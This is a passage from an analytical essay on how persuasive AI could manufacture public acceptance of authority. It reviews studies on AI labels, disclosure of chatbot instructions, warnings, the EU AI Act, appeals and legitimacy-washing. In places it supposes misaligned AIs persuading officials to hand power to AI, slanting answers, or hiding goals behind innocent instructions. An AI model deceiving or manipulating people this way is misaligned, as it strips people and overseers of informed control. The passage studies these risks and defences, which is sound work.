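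Engineers know that models can mislead, but they also use them constantly. The analysts in Anthropic's coin-toss experiment had similar skills, and they mostly followed the agent. But they were choosing between two reasonable methods, and an engineer asked to approve an unexplained change to a powerful model has more reason to be careful. Engineers are a less important audience in the gradual scenario, because the companies can replace workers openly and their engineers have nothing to discover.

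### Rivals and habits of suspicion

If every party, company and campaign group had a persuasive AI, and these AIs reached the same people, their effects might cancel out because people would hear good arguments on every side. If one side's AI reached more people, it could still shift average opinion. Suppose two assistants are equally persuasive, and each moves its users by nine points, one towards automated government and the other away from it. If 80% of people use the first and 20% use the second, average opinion moves by 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4 points towards automated government.

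A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI would spread power more widely if it made everyone persuasive, because many more people would compete for influence and each would have less. A reply suggests the opposite, that a small group with the most expensive machinery could gain power over everyone else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the same possibility about the firms that own the best systems. The existing evidence supports a mixture of the two. Persuasive skill will probably spread, since a model small enough to run on a laptop can be nearly as persuasive as a leading one. But an audience of hundreds of millions or a place inside a ministry's computer network is much harder to copy.

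Rival AIs offer even less protection to an official who relies on a single AI adviser. A second AI would have to try to expose the first and be in a position to do so. Even if it succeeded, the official might stop trusting both, side with the one she was used to, or dismiss what it exposed as a glitch. If she did stop trusting her AI, colleagues who still trusted theirs might get more done, which would put pressure on her to trust hers again.

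People also learn to resist persuasion. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's objection that society isn't like a computer that a hacker can suddenly take over, because people notice odd events and push back. The partisan warnings that made ChatGPT less persuasive are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues agree that societies develop "antibodies" to new dangers such as spam, but think this takes time and that AI could produce new tricks faster than people learn to recognise them.

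People probably adapt best to a campaign that uses the same method on millions of them for years, since someone is likely to notice and tell the others. Adaptation works less well against a lie that a minister hears once, the night before she signs an order. In the gradual scenario, people may have plenty of time to adapt, but they first have to see a problem, and they may not see one while their society is getting richer.

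### Giving up power, and ruling without consent

People's self-interest may not stop them from giving up power to an AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that the AI could present almost any request as good for the person who hears it. A general won't easily believe that the country no longer needs generals, but a minister who lets AI draft her policies may look more competent and win the next election, even though her office becomes less important each year. The politician in the post's example would keep her job after sacking her adviser, but would depend more on the AI. Self-interest therefore protects well against a visible, personal loss of power, but poorly against a loss that falls on one's successors or on everyone a little.

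The hardest objection to this idea is that a ruler with automated police wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a state that could predict unrest and prevent it. If machines can watch everyone, arrest protesters and run the economy, it hardly matters whether people consider the ruler legitimate.

This may be correct once the ruler controls the police machines, but before then people would have to vote for the budgets, build the machines, connect them to government databases and hand over control. Some of them could refuse at any stage, and persuasion could help him win their cooperation during those years. Even afterwards, he might find it easier to govern people who accept him, and he would have good reason to worry about the few engineers who could still change the orders the machines follow.

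## What protects people from manipulated acceptance?

A few engineers who might refuse a ruler's orders give everyone else little protection. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed other protections, such as warning the people who hear a message, limiting what developers may build, and requiring authorities to explain and correct their decisions. Most of these protect against only some sources of influence, and a government that writes the rules is the hardest to restrain.

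### Labels for AI text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The act also requires labels on AI-generated content. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have set similar rules, but neither passed.

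In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelling a text as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. They had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

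The messages raised support by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the results make a reduction of more than about two points unlikely. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so people hadn't overlooked it.

The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, and "expert AI model" is more flattering than the labels a law would require. Earlier findings were also more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a person. But a labelling law would mostly add AI labels where there are now none, and Gallegos and colleagues found that adding one had essentially no effect.

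### Disclosing the purpose

In the week before Article 50 took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared this kind of label with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that represented a campaign for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was doing so. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

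| What people saw | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In all three groups, 98% to 99% knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Knowing that an AI wrote something also gives a reader little reason to doubt it, because an AI can write a balanced summary as easily as a one-sided one.

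The instructions gave people a reason to wonder what the chatbot was leaving out. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't clearly angrier. The disclosure put them in roughly the position of the citizens in the lenient-test example, who could allow for the ministries' motives. But people who know that a speaker is biased still don't know which facts are missing, which may be one reason half the effect remained. Another possible reason is that some of the chatbot's arguments were good.

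Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which mattered most. If people reacted mainly to the order to hide the aim, an openly persuasive campaign would lose less influence by disclosing its instructions. The effect of disclosure may also weaken once people have seen many such notices.

### Warnings that need no confession

A disclosure of intent depends on someone admitting it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a general warning that requires no such admission. They told participants that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

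In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI argued with participants about politics, usually against their own view. A warning beforehand reduced the change in opinion by about 48%, which was only about two points out of 100. Telling some participants as well which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, but only the smaller experiment tested this, so a modest benefit remains possible. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

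DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias, by contrast, had no detectable effect, perhaps because it included the almost reassuring statement that developers try to prevent bias. Orchinik and Rand warned people that someone might be using the AI to manipulate them.

A general warning could also make people resist an AI that is right. Encouragingly, the warning didn't clearly reduce trust in generative AI in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but the researchers didn't test whether it made accurate corrections less effective.

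Warnings can also appear during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that flags manipulative tactics such as flattery, and shows how they work and what hidden aim they may serve. They tested it on 488 people who sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the flags moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than those who didn't.

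This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the AI's objective because they had set it, whereas someone building such a tool for ordinary assistants would have to infer the objective from the answers. Flattery is also easier to flag than an omission. If an assistant calmly described the benefit system but left out the fourteen-month wait for an appeal, the interface could warn users only if it already had information about the wait.

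### When disclosure does little

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much weaker effect from disclosure. Across two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. When people used an ordinary search page with these books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to take one, 61.2% did. A warning that the chatbot would promote some products, together with "Sponsored" labels, reduced this to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

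Shoppers may not mind that someone is promoting a book if it looks good. They also had no existing opinion to defend about most of the books, whereas people who argue with a chatbot about housing policy usually have at least some view already.

A claimant with a confusing letter is in some ways more like the shopper. She has asked for help with something she knows little about, and she has no other explanation to compare the answer with. A disclosure might therefore protect her less than it protected the British participants. But she has far more at stake than someone choosing a free book, which may make her more careful.

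These measures also depend on who has to cooperate. Compulsory disclosure could expose a company or campaign that hides its aims, if inspectors can compare the notice with the real instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend binding, auditable disclosures for this reason. But there is no intent to disclose if many assistants drift towards the same view by accident, and an AI with goals of its own might have innocent instructions. A general warning could still help in both cases, but a government could use such warnings to teach schoolchildren to distrust foreign chatbots and trust its own.

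### Limits on developers

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act goes further than disclosure and bans some manipulation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the aim or the effect. The ban has been in force since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

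Suppose the benefit ministry paid a company to make its assistant discourage appeals with false claims about the deadline. A claimant who missed the deadline and lost her home would have a strong case, because she could point to the false claim, the decision it led to and the harm. But if the assistant only persuaded her neighbour that the system has a right to decide, he would have made no particular decision and lost nothing a court could measure. The ban therefore protects people better against harmful decisions than against manipulated beliefs about who should rule.

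The act is also weaker against governments than against companies. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and each member state decides to what extent regulators may fine its own public bodies. But an EU rule is harder for one minister to change than a national one.

AI companies have set some limits for themselves. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which identifies dangerous capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. But in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning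 and investigations of misuse.

A capability threshold could give early warning of an unusually persuasive model, including one that might later pursue its own goals. But a widely used assistant could slant its answers without coming near the threshold, and even a mediocre ability to persuade matters if the model reaches everyone. Limits on campaigning restrict customers who rent the model much more than the company that owns it, because the company can rewrite its own policies.

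Requiring models to be accurate would also weaken misleading campaigns, as Costello and colleagues found, but accurate models could still mislead people by telling them only selected truths.

### Reasons, review and appeal

An authority can be easier to check than the messages about it. Even if a claimant's AI assistant praises the benefit system, she will learn something about the system from her own appeal, whether it succeeds in three weeks or takes fourteen months.

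Abiri proposes that lawmakers and agencies should make the rules for important AI systems in institutions the public already recognises, such as parliaments. People should be able to find the rules in plain language and see what changed and why. Anyone affected should also get a "credible second look" at a decision, which requires several things:

- The authority publishes short deadlines and doesn't treat its own silence as a refusal.
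- The reviewer is impartial and has access to the records behind the decision.
- The reviewer can correct the result, and explains it in terms of the published rules.
- A public register lists appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules that followed.

The register might have made a large difference in the Robodebt case, where tribunal members rejected income averaging only in private rulings. If claimants, journalists and AI assistants had been able to read those rulings, each new claimant would have had a reason to doubt her own debt.

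Human review needs similar conditions, or a caseworker may do little more than sign the AI's draft. An outside audit needs to be strong enough to expose most false claims, because in the ministries example a weak audit left the public no better off.

Reviews and audits work whatever the source of an error or slant, because reviewers examine the decision and don't need to guess at motives. They could protect a claimant against a minister's deception, a company's carelessness or a drift in the assistants' answers. But they don't stop persuasion, and they protect only people who know they can appeal, so even a good tribunal could go unused if an assistant never mentions appeals.

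### Safeguards that mainly reassure

Procedures that only look good can have the same effect on the public as good ones. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system had calculated their welfare payment. The researchers varied who had to answer for mistakes and who supervised them, and each participant judged three versions.

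People trusted the arrangement about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale when the officials who operated the system were accountable for it than when its developers were. They also preferred supervision by citizens to supervision by political leaders or experts, by less than 0.2 points. These effects are small, perhaps because nothing went wrong in the story. *Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?* (2024) also found that accountability to citizens raised perceived legitimacy, in a Dutch experiment that had 1,574 participants and didn't involve AI.

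Both experiments measured reactions to a description. A panel of citizens that could neither read the code nor overturn a decision might reassure people more than a panel of experts that could find the faults. A ministry that cared only about public approval would therefore choose the citizens and give them no powers.

Abiri calls this "legitimacy-washing" and cites a Chinese study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which presenting a policy in legal form raised its perceived legitimacy, even when the policy was online censorship and the law came without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as neutrality and a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. This suggests that manipulators have the most to gain from faking the same features that should make people accept a decision.

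### Accepting a decision you voted against

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows this problem unusually clearly. The tool was meant to strengthen losers' consent, political scientists' term for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result. Every democracy needs such consent, because otherwise each defeat would be a reason to stop obeying the law.

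The researchers recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, one of which would raise the minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and views. Separately, about half used a display of other participants, arranged by an AI's prediction of how strongly they would support each proposal. Those who used the display opened at least three profiles of people with different views, where they could read about each person's experiences and hear the person describe them. Then everyone learned that the decision had gone against them.

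People who had used the display trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood them better, by 0.77. They were also 0.34 standard deviations more willing to abide by the decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their support for the policies didn't clearly change.

This looks like a success for fair procedure. People heard their opponents' reasons and came to respect the result without giving up their own opinions. A nurse's account of staff shortages is relevant to judging a vote about hiring.

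But the researchers had simulated the results so that every participant would lose. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage were told that it had failed, and opponents were told that it had passed. The profiles contained recordings of real people, but the researchers chose which ones to show so that average support matched the simulated result.

Fulay and colleagues chose this design for a good reason, because people examine a procedure most closely when they lose. Trust rose on average among people who had received made-up results, so the rise can't be evidence that the results were sound. The researchers didn't set out to show that a display can lead people to accept a false result. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, then decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording among them.

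The display also increased trust much less among people who had taken the AI interview. Their estimated gain was 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted more negatively to losing.

### How to tell the difference

Suppose the benefit ministry used such a display to explain a cut in payments. Claimants would hear from taxpayers, caseworkers and other claimants, and many would probably accept the cut more readily. To judge whether the ministry had earned their acceptance, we would need to know whether it could have produced the same display for an unfair decision.

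Bayes's rule shows why. Suppose 30% of ministries decide fairly, and all of these can produce a convincing display. If every unfair ministry can produce one too, a citizen who sees a display should still think there is only a 30% chance that the decision was fair. If only one unfair ministry in seven can, the chance rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%.

The display is therefore useful evidence only if it is hard to fake. An independent body could choose the profiles at random and publish the full count, and voters could check that the count included their own votes. These steps would have exposed the simulated results in the experiment. They wouldn't show that the proposal was wise, or that the ministry had offered voters a reasonable choice.

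Researchers could test the tool more directly by showing some people an honest display of a real vote and others a rigged display of a false one, then letting both groups use the tool to check what they saw. A good tool would raise trust in the honest vote and lower it in the rigged one. If trust rose equally in both groups, the tool would produce acceptance whether or not the authority deserved it.

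They could also explain to people how the display had influenced them and ask again. Salvi and colleagues did something similar after their e-book experiment, when they revealed which books they had promoted and let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by about one point among those who had used the search page. Most people who had kept their book still kept it. This method is close to Williams's idea of asking whether a belief would survive knowledge of its origin, and it has the same weakness, because a person who has heard only the ministry's side may have no good reason to reconsider.

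The losers' options after a decision also matter. In interviews, some of Fulay and colleagues' participants wanted to revise proposals, vote again or hear a better reason for the result than majority support. One felt bound to honour a decision but still free to protest and write letters about it. If the ministry's display came with a quick appeal that claimants sometimes won, their acceptance would be a response to a procedure they could use. If the display replaced an appeal, the ministry would have given claimants a reason to feel heard while making sure that nothing they said could change the result.

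### A government that writes the rules

A government could defeat many of these protections without abolishing them. It could exempt public information services from a rule that every chatbot disclose its sponsor. It could also appoint the auditors, choose the citizens for the supervisory panel and define "manipulation" to include criticism of the benefit system. Each protection would then restrain the government's rivals and make its own messages look more trustworthy.

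Protection against a government therefore depends on people it can't easily dismiss or punish. A court can order it to release records, an opposition party can demand to see the instructions given to an official assistant, and a university can test how assistants describe the benefit system before and after a new contract. They all need access to the evidence and a way to reach claimants, but they don't need to control all the information claimants receive.

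A government that controlled the courts, the universities and the press could block all of this. People would then depend on sources it didn't control, but the students in Beijing rarely looked for such sources until someone encouraged them.
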